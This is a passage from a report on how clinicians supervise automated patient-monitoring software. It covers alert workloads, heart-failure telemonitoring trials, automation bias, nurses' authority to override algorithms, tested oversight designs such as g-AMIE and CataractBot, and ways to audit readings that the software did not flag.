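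The algorithm had flagged these episodes, but they went no further because an analysis step in the software was disabled, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024), which lists the cause as "use error". Philips (2025) calls it a software configuration issue and says that it found the problem itself and that the service now works normally. The FDA's entry lists 41,282 customers but only one copy of the software, so a single wrong setting could affect patients across the country.

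The fault probably lasted so long because a doctor who receives no alert assumes that nothing happened, even if an alert was lost. A service can detect this kind of failure by counting events, since every event the software receives should either reach a technician or be logged as deliberately discarded. It can also send a simulated emergency through the whole route each day and check that the right person responds.

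Philips wrote to customers on 18 December 2024, five months after the last affected recordings. It left doctors to choose which patients' recordings it should process again and to inform those patients. If the reprocessing finds urgent events, Philips lists them in a summary report and does not notify the practice through its usual channels.

### Alarm fatigue

Staff can also receive an alert and not act on it. With alarm fatigue, people respond more slowly or stop responding because so many earlier alarms needed no action. The numbers are most extreme in intensive care. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted more than 2.5 million alarms from 77 beds in San Francisco in 31 days. Most were silent, but 187 per bed per day made a sound, or about one every eight minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 heart-rhythm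 alarms and found that 89% were false.

Home monitoring produces far fewer alerts per patient, but one nurse may cover many more patients. In Tele-HF, a large American trial of home monitoring, patients averaged 35 alerts over six months, or about one every five days. A nurse responsible for 300 such patients would get nearly 60 alerts a day.

Researchers often measure fatigue by the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss. Kim and colleagues cite rates from 37.9% to 59.6% for remote monitoring and other decision-support software, and a finding that only 15% of alerts were clinically relevant. If that 15% figure held everywhere, clinicians who dismissed 60% of alerts would still be acting on many that didn't matter. A high override rate may therefore mean that staff are tired, or that they are correctly dismissing irrelevant alerts.

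Response times are better evidence. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work for *Association between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on the ward needed no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer she took to respond to the next one. Some of that delay may come from busy shifts, which bring more alarms and leave less time for each.

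### How many people the alerts need

The table shows how much staff time a clinic would need at each of Sentinel's two alert rates if it receives 1,000 readings a day and each contact takes ten minutes. The last column covers only the emergency ratings.

| | Contacts a day | Staff-hours | Contacts due within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, 500-reading sample | 332 | 55 | 126 |
| Sentinel, 100-reading sample | 104 | 17 | 36 |
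| Fixed rules, 500-reading sample | 558 | 93 | none (no emergency level) |

At ten minutes a call, a nurse who spends six hours of a shift on calls could handle 36. The clinic would need about nine nurses a day at the higher rate and three at the lower one. It would make fewer calls when several alerts concern the same patient, but ten minutes is optimistic if the nurse has to ring three times, find a doctor and write up the result. At 20 minutes a call, the clinic would need 111 hours of nursing time a day at the higher rate.

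About 64% of Sentinel's alerts were correct by the clinicians' standard. If that rate held, about 20 of the 55 hours would go to patients who could have waited.

The work is also unevenly spread over the day, because patients who weigh themselves on waking all send their readings at about the same time. If half of the 126 emergency contacts came in between seven and nine in the morning, they would create 10.5 hours of work in two hours, enough to occupy more than five nurses full time. Urgent cases would wait, and a clinic staffed for the daily average would miss the one-hour limit every morning. It could spread the work by asking patients to measure at different times, but a patient's weights would be harder to compare if the time kept changing.

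### Three trials in heart failure

The best evidence on whether home monitoring helps patients comes from heart failure. *Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure* (Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues, 2010) reports the results of Tele-HF, a trial that randomly assigned 1,653 recently hospitalised patients to monitoring or usual care. Monitored patients phoned an automated line every day and entered their weight and symptoms on the keypad, and certain answers triggered an alert. Staff at the patient's cardiology practice reviewed the answers on weekdays, and the protocol required them to contact the patient about every alert. Within six months, 52.3% of the monitored patients and 51.5% of those receiving usual care had died or been readmitted to hospital.

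BEAT-HF added more human contact. Call-centre nurses gave patients a series of nine coaching calls, and phoned patients and their doctors when a reading triggered an alert, according to the trial's protocol, *A remote monitoring and telephone nurse coaching intervention to reduce readmissions*. *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring After Discharge of Hospitalized Patients* (Ong, Romano and colleagues, 2016) also found no benefit, with 50.8% of monitored patients and 49.2% of the others back in hospital within six months.

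By contrast, the German trial TIM-HF2 found fewer deaths among monitored patients. *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)* (Koehler, Koehler and colleagues, 2018) describes a centre in Berlin where doctors and nurses worked during the day and two doctors were on call at night, one of them on site. Every day, patients sent the centre their weight, blood pressure, blood oxygen, heart rhythm and a rating of how they felt. Over about a year, 61 of 765 monitored patients died, compared with 89 of 773 who had usual care. That is about one fewer death for every 28 patients monitored for a year. The death rate was 30% lower with monitoring (hazard ratio 0.70).

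| | Tele-HF | BEAT-HF | TIM-HF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,653 | 1,437 | 1,538 |
| Who answered alerts | Cardiology practices, on weekdays | Call-centre nurses | Doctors and nurses, day and night |
| Patients who kept sending readings | 55% of those who ever called were calling at least three times a week at the end | 52% sent readings on more than half of days | 97% sent at least 70% of daily readings |
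| Main outcome, monitored and usual care | 52.3% and 51.5% died or readmitted | 50.8% and 49.2% readmitted | 4.9% and 6.6% of days lost to death or unplanned heart-related hospital stays |

The BEAT-HF figure for patients who kept sending readings comes from *Error in Text and Table*, a correction to the original paper.

The 30% reduction in deaths in the German trial is good news, but it is uncertain. The confidence interval for deaths runs from 0.50 to 0.96, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 50%. When Koehler and colleagues counted deaths up to day 393 for everyone in the analysis, including patients who had left the trial early, the ratio was 0.74 and the interval reached 1.02, which includes no effect. The analysis also left out 31 patients assigned to monitoring, most of whom never started it, but only 2 assigned to usual care. Monitoring did not significantly reduce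 the days patients spent in hospital for unplanned heart problems and did not improve their quality of life.

### What made the German trial different

Kim and colleagues blame the earlier failures largely on staff receiving too many alerts. Tele-HF's numbers don't fit this explanation very well. The trial produced 29,163 alerts across 33 practices, with about 25 monitored patients each. If each practice's alerts arrived over three years, its staff received on average little more than one per working day. Some practices were much larger than others, but few can have received more alerts than their staff could handle.

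The alerts may still have been of little use. In TIM-HF2, staff contacted patients about worrying readings 4,324 times, or fewer than six times per patient in a year. The rules in Tele-HF required about 35 contacts per patient in six months. Staff therefore contacted patients about their readings far less often in the trial that helped patients, which supports filtering readings before anyone calls a patient.

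More often, the Berlin doctors changed treatment. They made 3,546 changes to medication, almost five per patient. Koehler and colleagues think that much of the benefit came from raising patients to the recommended doses of their heart drugs and adjusting diuretics promptly. Only part of that depends on an alert, because a doctor who looks at a patient's record regularly will notice that a dose is too low even if every reading is normal. In Tele-HF, clinicians did not record their responses systematically, so nobody can tell how often an alert led to a new prescription.

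Doctors on duty day and night can't be the whole explanation, because the first TIM-HF trial had them too. That trial found no significant effect on deaths, according to *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure*, a review of the German programme. Its researchers then noticed that patients who had recently been in hospital and did not have major depression seemed to benefit, and they designed TIM-HF2 around such patients. Subgroup findings are often flukes, but the new trial supported this one, which makes it more credible. However, the patients in Tele-HF and BEAT-HF had also just been in hospital, so the lack of a recent admission doesn't explain why those trials failed.

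Patients in TIM-HF2 were also much more reliable about sending readings. Staff contacted anyone whose data did not arrive within 24 hours, and the exclusion of patients with major depression may have helped. In Tele-HF, 14% of patients never called the system. The three trials differ in too many ways to separate the effect of faster treatment from that of better data. The German service most likely needed both, though chance may also have made its effect look larger than it is.

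Later studies mostly found the same. *Digital Health Strategies in Heart Failure*, which pooled 16 trials with 8,618 patients, found a 21% lower risk of death with structured remote management like the Berlin centre's. With home monitoring alone, the reduction was 7% and not statistically significant. In *Remote Monitoring and Behavioral Economics in Managing Heart Failure*, Asch, Troxel and colleagues (2022) paid patients to weigh themselves and take their diuretics, but found no significant difference in readmissions or deaths among 552 people.

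A German telemedicine network didn't reduce deaths either. *A Cross-Sectoral Telemedicine Network (sekTOR-HF) for Patients with Heart Failure* followed patients for 33 months, although the monitoring lasted only 12. It also notes that the benefit in TIM-HF2 was no longer detectable a year after the service ended. The benefit would fade if the service worked by constantly adjusting treatment, but also if the original result was due to chance.

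The Berlin model is expensive. Four doctors and five nurses worked full-time during the day. The centre looked after an average of only about 160 of the trial's monitored patients at a time, because patients joined over nearly four years and stayed for one year each. NIHR Evidence's *Telemedicine programme can prolong life for heart failure patients*, a British commentary on the trial, says that the cost is likely to be high and that more detail about usual care would have been useful.

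Kim and colleagues claim too much when they present Sentinel, at 34 cents per reading, as an affordable route to the same benefit. The Berlin centre already had software that sorted patients by priority, so staff were not reading a million measurements by hand. A language-model agent might take over some of the 38,694 case reviews that doctors and nurses carried out, which would be a real saving. But it would not replace the people who changed the prescriptions, and the trial gives no reason to think that patients would live longer without them.

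### Randomized trials in hospitals

An early randomized trial found little benefit from alerts on hospital wards, even though responders there are minutes away and should be able to act on an alert more easily. *A Randomized Trial of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alerts Sent to a Rapid Response Team* (Kollef and colleagues, 2014) studied 571 patients whose records triggered an alert. The software sent the alert to a rapid response nurse for half of them and sent nothing for the rest. The two groups had nearly the same rates of death and transfer to intensive care, although the patients whose alerts were sent went home about a day earlier. A trial of this size could have missed a modest effect on deaths.

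Two much larger trials since then have found fewer deaths. One tested CONCERN, a warning score based on nurses' record-keeping. Nurses check on a patient more often and write more comments when something worries them, and the software treats this as a sign of risk. Rossetti and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, randomly assigned 74 hospital units to see the score or to carry on as usual. Across about 60,000 hospital stays, patients' risk of dying at any given moment was 36% lower in the units with the score. Their risk of an unplanned move to intensive care was 25% higher, probably because staff acted on the warnings. A 36% reduction is surprisingly large for a warning score, and other hospitals should repeat the trial before anyone relies on that figure.

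The other trial used a much simpler alert. Arabi and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, tested a rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and consciousness, switching it on in 45 wards in Saudi Arabia in random order. After adjustment, patients were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days when the alerts were on. A simple rule with a reliable response can apparently save lives, though a trained model may detect sepsis more accurately.

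### Studies without random assignment

The best-known success is Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor, which runs in the company's hospitals in Northern California. Its alerts go to nurses at a remote centre, who read the patient's record and call the hospital's rapid response team only if they are concerned. This spares ward staff most of the false alarms. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) studied 19 hospitals that switched the system on at different times. Among patients who crossed the alert threshold, deaths within 30 days were 16% lower where the system was running than where it was not yet running. This is stronger evidence than a plain before-and-after comparison, because some hospitals served as controls at the same time. But the order in which hospitals started was not random, and other improvements may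 have arrived together with the system.

TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, has weaker support. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022) covers 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours were 18.7% less likely to die in hospital than the rest, after adjustment for how ill they were. Because every patient had an alert, the study compares fast responses with slow ones, not alerts with no alerts. Clinicians may respond fastest when the case is clear or the ward is calm, and patients may do better then anyway. Suchi Saria, who led the work, founded a company that sells the technology.

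The evidence from St. Luke's is a simple before-and-after comparison. By the hospital's own account in The Philadelphia Inquirer, cardiac arrests fell by 34% between 2022 and 2024, after it began using Epic's Deterioration Index with its remote response centre. Emergency transfers to intensive care fell by 12%, and survival after a cardiac arrest rose from 24% to 36%. The hospital counts the drop in transfers as a success, but the CONCERN trial found more transfers and fewer deaths, so the number of transfers alone doesn't show whether patients are safer.

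For every 100 cardiac arrests in 2022, 24 patients survived and 76 died. The combined figures imply 66 arrests two years later, with 24 survivors and 42 deaths. The entire drop was in fatal arrests. Perhaps the alerts brought doctors to the bedside before the heart stopped. But the numbers would look the same if staff had agreed with more dying patients not to attempt resuscitation, since hospitals usually count an arrest only when a team tries to restart the heart. The pandemic, which was still filling hospitals in 2022, may also explain some of the drop. A count of all deaths, with and without attempted resuscitation, would help to tell these explanations apart.

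## What a human supervisor can and cannot catch

A nurse who sees only a monitoring bot's alerts can dismiss the false ones. But if the bot rates a dangerous reading as harmless, she gets no alert and has no reason to check that patient's record.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, Sentinel left 323 readings unflagged, and the majority of the clinicians had rated 12 of them (3.7%) urgent or emergency. If a clinic received 1,000 readings a day and Sentinel flagged about a third of them, as it did in that sample, 668 would raise no alert, including about 25 urgent or emergency readings that it missed. A supervisor who saw only the alerts would find none of those 25, even if they correctly removed every false alarm.

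The estimate is higher if one worried clinician is enough to justify a call. By that standard, Sentinel's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 92% imply that at least one clinician wanted contact within a day for 35 of the 334 readings it left unflagged, including those without a majority rating. That is 10.5%, or about 70 readings a day in the same clinic.

The published totals imply that Sentinel had rated 10 or 11 of the 12 missed cases "monitor" and the other one or two "not an issue". Staff would therefore look at most of the missed cases eventually, in the 14-day review.

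### Two checkers, two ways to combine them

Adding a human judgement can raise or lower the number of cases caught. Suppose the bot catches 90% of true cases and a clinician working alone catches 60%, the share of emergencies that clinicians caught in the Sentinel study. If a patient gets help only when both agree, they catch 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of cases. If either can raise the alarm, they miss only the 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% of cases that both miss, and catch 96%.

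When a nurse at a remote centre must confirm each of the bot's alerts before anyone calls the ward, an alarm requires both to agree. If either can raise the alarm alone, someone must also check patients the bot has not flagged, as ward nurses do on their rounds. This arrangement also produces more false alarms. If the bot and the clinician each independently flag 10% of the patients who are fine, requiring agreement cuts false alarms to 1% of those patients, while letting either one act raises them to 19%.

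Multiplying the error rates is valid only if the cases that the bot misses are no harder for the clinician than the rest. Usually they are harder. Suppose half of all cases are obvious and half are subtle. The bot catches every obvious case and 80% of the subtle ones, while the clinician catches 90% and 30%. Their averages are still 90% and 60%, but the combined figures change:

| | Both must agree | Either can raise the alarm |
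|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 54% | 96% |
| Subtle cases are hard for both | 57% | 93% |
| Clinician catches only cases the bot also catches | 60% | 90% |

In the middle row, the bot and the clinician both miss 7% of cases, up from 4%. In the bottom row, the clinician catches no cases that the bot misses.

A clinic moves towards the bottom row when the bot and the nurse rely on the same information. If the record lists the wrong dose of a diuretic, both will reason from the wrong dose. If the nurse reads the bot's summary instead of the record, she will also miss whatever the summary leaves out. And if she sees the bot's rating before she forms her own view, she may partly copy it.

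Copying has a different effect when the nurse must confirm alerts. A nurse who sees the bot's reasons will confirm more true alerts than the 60% she would have found alone. If she confirms everything, the pair catches 90%, but she no longer removes any false alarms.

### When the software is wrong and the clinician agrees

Some experiments on automation bias make the software wrong on purpose. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI predictions, the clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly. Predictions from a normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations of the biased model's predictions did not significantly reduce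 this loss of accuracy.

Experience helps people catch an AI system's errors, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every experience level graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

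Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. They randomly assigned the doctors to receive either sound advice from a language model on six cases, or advice with planted errors in three of them. The doctors given sound advice scored 84.9%, and those given the planted errors scored 73.3%. If the errors didn't affect scores on the three cases without them, they lowered scores on the other three by about 23 points on average.

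These tests are harsh, since no clinic would keep a bot that was wrong half the time. But a reliable bot's rare errors could be harder to notice.

Clinicians also fail to use correct advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with the model scored 76%, those without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. A supervisor who can overrule a bot will therefore overrule some of its correct decisions.

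When a bot misses an alert, its supervisor has no suggestion to examine. The closest experiment to this situation tested students in a simulated cockpit. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some of the students an aid that announced most events but missed a few. Students without the aid noticed 97% of those few events, while students with it noticed 59%, although their instruments showed the same information. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) found a similar pattern among people reading mammograms in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Readers were less likely to find cancers when the software had left them unmarked. If nurses react the same way, a bot could make them less alert to patients it has not flagged, even those in front of them.

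### Looking for something rare

A clinic could also ask someone to review the unflagged readings. The nurse practitioners in the Sentinel study took about 25 seconds per reading when they had a prepared summary of the patient's record. At that speed, reviewing 668 readings a day would take about four and a half hours, which some clinics could afford.

The reader would find about 17 of the 25 misses if they did as well as the clinicians in that study, who on average caught 69.5% of the cases that two colleagues agreed needed attention within a day. The reader would probably find fewer, because these cases were hard for the bot.

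The task is even harder when problems are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with known cancers to the normal workload of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a set where half had cancer. People who seldom find anything become quicker to decide that nothing is there. A nurse reading unflagged vital signs would be in a similar position, since more than 96% of those readings would be fine.

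Psychologists often describe a second problem, in which attention fades during a long watch. The evidence for this among clinicians is weaker. In the English screening programme, two readers check each mammogram. If both tire towards the end of a batch, reversing the order for one of them should catch more cancers. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested this in a randomized trial of nearly 1.2 million women, *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection*, and found that it made no difference. However, radiologists work through a batch at their own pace, which a technician watching live signals cannot do.

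### Losing the skill to take over

A supervisor who can no longer do the task herself cannot recognise a wrong answer or take over when the software fails. The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which software marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software but did not use it for every patient. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of those performed without it in the three months after.

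That is a large drop in a short time, but there are other possible explanations. Nobody assigned patients at random to have the software on or off, so the two groups may have differed. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the later period, and tired doctors find fewer growths. The study gives good reason to look for the same effect in nurses, but it can't show how quickly a nurse loses the ability to judge vital signs.

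Automated monitoring may erode skills more than AI-assisted colonoscopy does, because the doctor still looks at the whole bowel, while a nurse who sees only alerts gets no practice with normal readings. She may lose her sense of how much a healthy patient's numbers vary, and new nurses might never acquire it.

### Time pressure and the number of patients

Time pressure does not seem to make people follow bad advice more often, though it may make the resulting errors worse. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 7% of cases, wrong advice led an expert to abandon an estimate that had been right. This happened no more often under a time limit, but the experts seemed to move further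 towards the wrong figure.

Taking more time does not guarantee better judgement. The slowest clinician in the Sentinel study spent a median of 28 seconds per reading and caught 16 of 30 cases needing attention within a day, while a physician who spent a median of 10.5 seconds caught 25 of 30. The study's six clinicians are too few to establish a pattern, but requiring supervisors to spend a minimum time on each alert would probably achieve little by itself.

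The number of patients per supervisor has a clearer effect. Segall, Hobbs and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Load Effects on Response Time to Critical Arrhythmias in Cardiac Telemetry*, randomly assigned 42 technicians to watch the simulated heart rhythms of 16 to 48 patients. Technicians watching 48 patients took significantly longer than those watching fewer to respond to ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that kills within minutes. The study tested people watching screens for one kind of emergency, so it does not set a limit of 48 patients for home monitoring, where most alerts can wait an hour.

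Hospitals do not always tell bedside staff how many patients each remote worker is watching. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) describes a Nevada hospital that had replaced the staff sitting beside patients at risk of falling with remote monitoring. A nurse there, under the pseudonym Alex, said that one worker watched patients at five sites. He thought the worker was in Oregon and did not know how many patients the worker watched in total. A nurse without that information cannot judge how far to rely on the remote worker and how often to check the patients in person.

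### Whether a nurse may overrule the software

Noticing an error does no good if the nurse has no power to act on it. National Nurses United, the largest American nursing union, surveyed 2,300 of its members in early 2024. Advisory Board (2024) reports that where software predicted patients' outcomes, risks or discharge needs, 40% of nurses could not change its scores to reflect their own judgement. *Risky Business*, the union's own account of the survey, reports that 29% could not override the software when they disagreed with how it had classified a patient.

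About half of the nurses in the survey said their hospitals used algorithms to measure how ill patients were, and about two-thirds said the computer's measure did not match their own assessment. The software may be poor, but nurses also disagree with each other, and the survey had no independent standard to show who was right. The union campaigns against these tools, and its members may not be typical of nurses.

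According to Healthcare Brew's *why nurses are protesting ai* (2024), nurses at UC Davis Medical Center in California could not question a result from the Epic Sepsis Model without a doctor's approval. The rule guards against a tired nurse who might dismiss a true alert, but most of the model's alerts are false, even in its second version, so a nurse who doubts one is usually right. Until a doctor agrees with her, she may have to start tests that the patient doesn't need. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Epic maintains that its sepsis model has improved outcomes in clinical studies.

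A better rule would treat raising an alarm and dismissing one differently. Any nurse should be able to call for help when the bot has raised no alarm, because this usually takes only a few minutes of somebody's time. A hospital could require a recorded reason or a second opinion within a fixed time for dismissing a serious alert. Nurses also need protection from blame when they overrule the software in good faith, or they won't use their permission to do so.

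### What nurses told AI Now

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, published Wells and Park's *AI Comes for Nursing* in November 2026. The study reports that hospitals often expect nurses to fit untested tools into their work without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes a mistake. It opens with an invented nurse, Susan, whose night shift combines the experiences of real nurses. She deals with at least eight kinds of AI in twelve hours. While she is checking on one patient, a "virtual nurse" whose name and location she never learns sends an alert that calls her to another. Later she checks AI-written summaries for errors. Each of these tools adds supervision to her work, and nothing in the story suggests that her other work has been reduced.

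According to El Financiero, the study draws on eight focus groups with 16 nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60. All belonged to National Nurses United. The study is useful for finding out what can go wrong, but Wells and Park acknowledge that they cannot tell how common these experiences are.

The sharpest dispute concerns Timpani, scheduling software that the hospital chain HCA Healthcare uses in more than 130 hospitals. Timpani helps determine how many nurses are present to answer a monitoring bot's alerts, though it does not monitor patients itself. Nurses told the researchers that its schedules had made them work six shifts in a row and, in one case, left an intensive care shift badly short of staff. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri said that nobody at his hospital could change the schedule, and that staff could contact the Nashville team in charge of it only through the app.

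HCA replied that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable way to measure the tool's effect. It says nursing leaders at each hospital can change or override the schedules, and its staff get 98% of the shifts they prefer. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't address the complaint about short-staffed shifts, because nurses can get the shifts they prefer and still have too many patients. The two accounts of who can override a schedule may both be true if managers have a power that ward staff don't know about or can't get anyone to use.

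A later union survey repeated the complaint. WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) reports that the union surveyed 256 nurses who use Timpani and concluded that the software had made understaffed shifts more likely. Palantir, which helped HCA build Timpani, had earlier called the union's claims baseless and said its products get patients into beds faster and prevent deaths. The obvious way to settle the matter would be to compare staffing and patient outcomes before and after Timpani arrived, but neither side has published such a comparison.

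Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports that hospitals also defend AI monitoring by saying it makes nurses more efficient and eases burnout and understaffing. Wells and Park reject the idea of a nursing shortage and blame understaffing on hospitals' cost-cutting. The cause matters for supervision because a hospital that installs a bot to employ fewer nurses also removes the people who would have caught the bot's mistakes. If the hospital can't find nurses, the bot instead covers hours when nobody would have looked.

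Not all nursing organisations are hostile to automated monitoring. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, which includes the American Nurses Association, told Hagland (2026), in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, that he sees promise in sepsis warnings. His example is a pulse that climbs from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours. A nurse may react only to the last figure, while software can connect the rise with a borderline fever and an old infection in the record. He worries that developers build such tools without nurses and then hand them over as extra work. When hospitals redesign triage, he wants them to include a nurse who works there as well as one who specialises in computer systems.

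### Oversight designs that researchers have tested

Google ran the most detailed test of a doctor approving an AI system's work before it takes effect. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a language-model system that interviews a patient by text but is not allowed to give personal medical advice. It writes up the case, proposes a diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor then reads the write-up and the full transcript, makes any necessary edits, and approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

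Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, with g-AMIE, a less experienced doctor, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant each doing one interview. The supervising doctors did not know whose work they were reviewing. They approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios, and reviewing took them about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken doctors in an earlier study.

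Independent doctors rated the overall result higher when g-AMIE did the interview than when a human did. How much the supervisors contributed is less clear. Their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. When a less experienced doctor had done the interview, edits improved the diagnosis in 12. g-AMIE may have left less to correct, which could explain part of the difference but not the 13 cases that got worse.

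The review caught some errors. g-AMIE occasionally got facts wrong, and in one case it overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues report that supervisors consistently corrected invented or misremembered details, which they could check against the transcript. But the transcript doesn't contain answers to questions g-AMIE never asked. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms on the examiners' list, more than either human group, and the supervisor had to notice the gap and request a follow-up to learn about the rest. A nurse who sees only alerts has the same problem.

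Supervisors also found the work tiring, partly because the system's notes were long. The study used actors and typed conversations, and some edits may have served purposes, such as billing, that the raters did not value. The results are a reason not to assume that a doctor's signature improves a decision, but they do not prove that doctors should stop checking.

Other designs let the bot reply before a human checks the answer. An early example was CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot for cataract surgery patients at an Indian eye hospital (Ramjee, Sachdeva et al., *CataractBot*, 2024). It answered immediately from a library of approved documents and marked each answer as unverified until a doctor or hospital coordinator confirmed or corrected it. In a trial with 49 participants, patients said they trusted the bot because of this verification. The delay in checking is acceptable for a question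 about washing one's hair after surgery, but it would be dangerous for advice on falling blood pressure, because a patient could act on the answer before anyone had checked it.

Mo, a chat assistant from the French health company Alan, shortens the delay. Vedadi and colleagues describe how a general practitioner must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes and can stop the conversation and take over. The company excludes high-risk conversations. This depends on available doctors, so it becomes expensive as the number of patients grows. ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India, saves expert time by sending nurse-midwives only the questions it can't answer, so nobody checks its confident wrong answers.

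In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women, a person still looked at every case. Software gave each mammogram a risk score, and one radiologist read the lower-risk images while two read the highest-risk ones, instead of two reading everything. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual double reading, and cut the number of radiologists' readings by 44%. A monitoring service could similarly have a nurse glance at every patient reading and use the bot to decide which ones get a longer look or a second opinion. This would save less labour than a bot that hides two-thirds of the readings.

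### Which remedies are worth having

Having the nurse record her own rating before she sees the bot's may reduce automation bias, but the evidence is mixed. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this approach with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave their own judgment first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomized study of 70 American doctors by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, doctors who judged first scored about 82% on diagnosis and those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, which was not a significant difference. Doctors without AI scored 75%.

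Judging first therefore does not reliably produce better decisions, but it makes the nurse's opinion more independent and records how often she disagrees with the bot. A clinic could reserve it for audits and doubtful alerts, where a second opinion is worth the extra time, and let nurses see the bot's reasons immediately when a patient may need help within the hour.

Test cases with known answers show whether supervisors are still paying attention. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. A clinic could insert an old reading with a misleading explanation from the bot and see whether the nurse objects. The software must reveal the test as soon as she responds, so that nobody phones a patient about it. One test a shift gives about 20 results per nurse in a month. If she misses 30% of them, her true miss rate could be from about 10% to 50%, which is too wide a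 range to judge her by. If ten nurses together missed 30%, the range would narrow to between 24% and 36%, which is enough to judge whether supervision as a whole works.

Capping the number of patients or alerts per supervisor has better support, at least for people watching live signals. The clinic also needs a rule for alerts above the cap. Otherwise they wait in a queue, which limits the nurses' workload but doesn't help patients. The clinic can call in another nurse, pass the excess to a second centre, or stop enrolling patients. Raising the bot's alert threshold on busy days would also keep the workload down, but it would leave more true cases unflagged when staff have the least time to look for them.

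None of these remedies finds the missed cases, so the clinic has to sample unflagged readings. At the 3.7% miss rate from the Sentinel study, about 25 of the 668 unflagged readings a day would be misses. A random 5% sample would contain 33 readings and, on average, about one miss. On more than a quarter of days it would contain none. At two minutes per reading, an auditor would spend over an hour to find roughly one patient, who may by then have waited a day.

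Sampling is much better for measuring the miss rate than for helping the patients whose readings were missed. After 30 days the auditor has seen about 1,000 unflagged readings and 37 misses. She can estimate from these that the true rate is between about 2.5% and 4.9%, provided she recognises a miss when she sees one. If a new version of the language model doubled the rate, a week's sample would contain about 17 misses instead of 9, and the clinic could go back to the old version.

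The clinic can find more misses with the same effort by sampling mainly from Sentinel's "monitor" ratings, where most of its misses were. A sample of 33 readings drawn only from that group would contain three or four misses. Some of the sample should still come from the "not an issue" ratings, because more of the misses could be there after an update.

The auditor should not know which readings the bot flagged. If she knows the bot flagged none of the readings in front of her, she will expect to find nothing and tend to agree with it. Mixing the 33 unflagged readings with 33 alerts and hiding the bot's ratings would give her a reason to read each one carefully, because about a third of them would be true cases.

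## Bots that change treatment themselves

A closed-loop system changes a patient's treatment itself instead of alerting staff and waiting for someone to act. This avoids the delay before a nurse responds, but a wrong reading can lead to a wrong dose before anyone sees it.

### How a closed loop works

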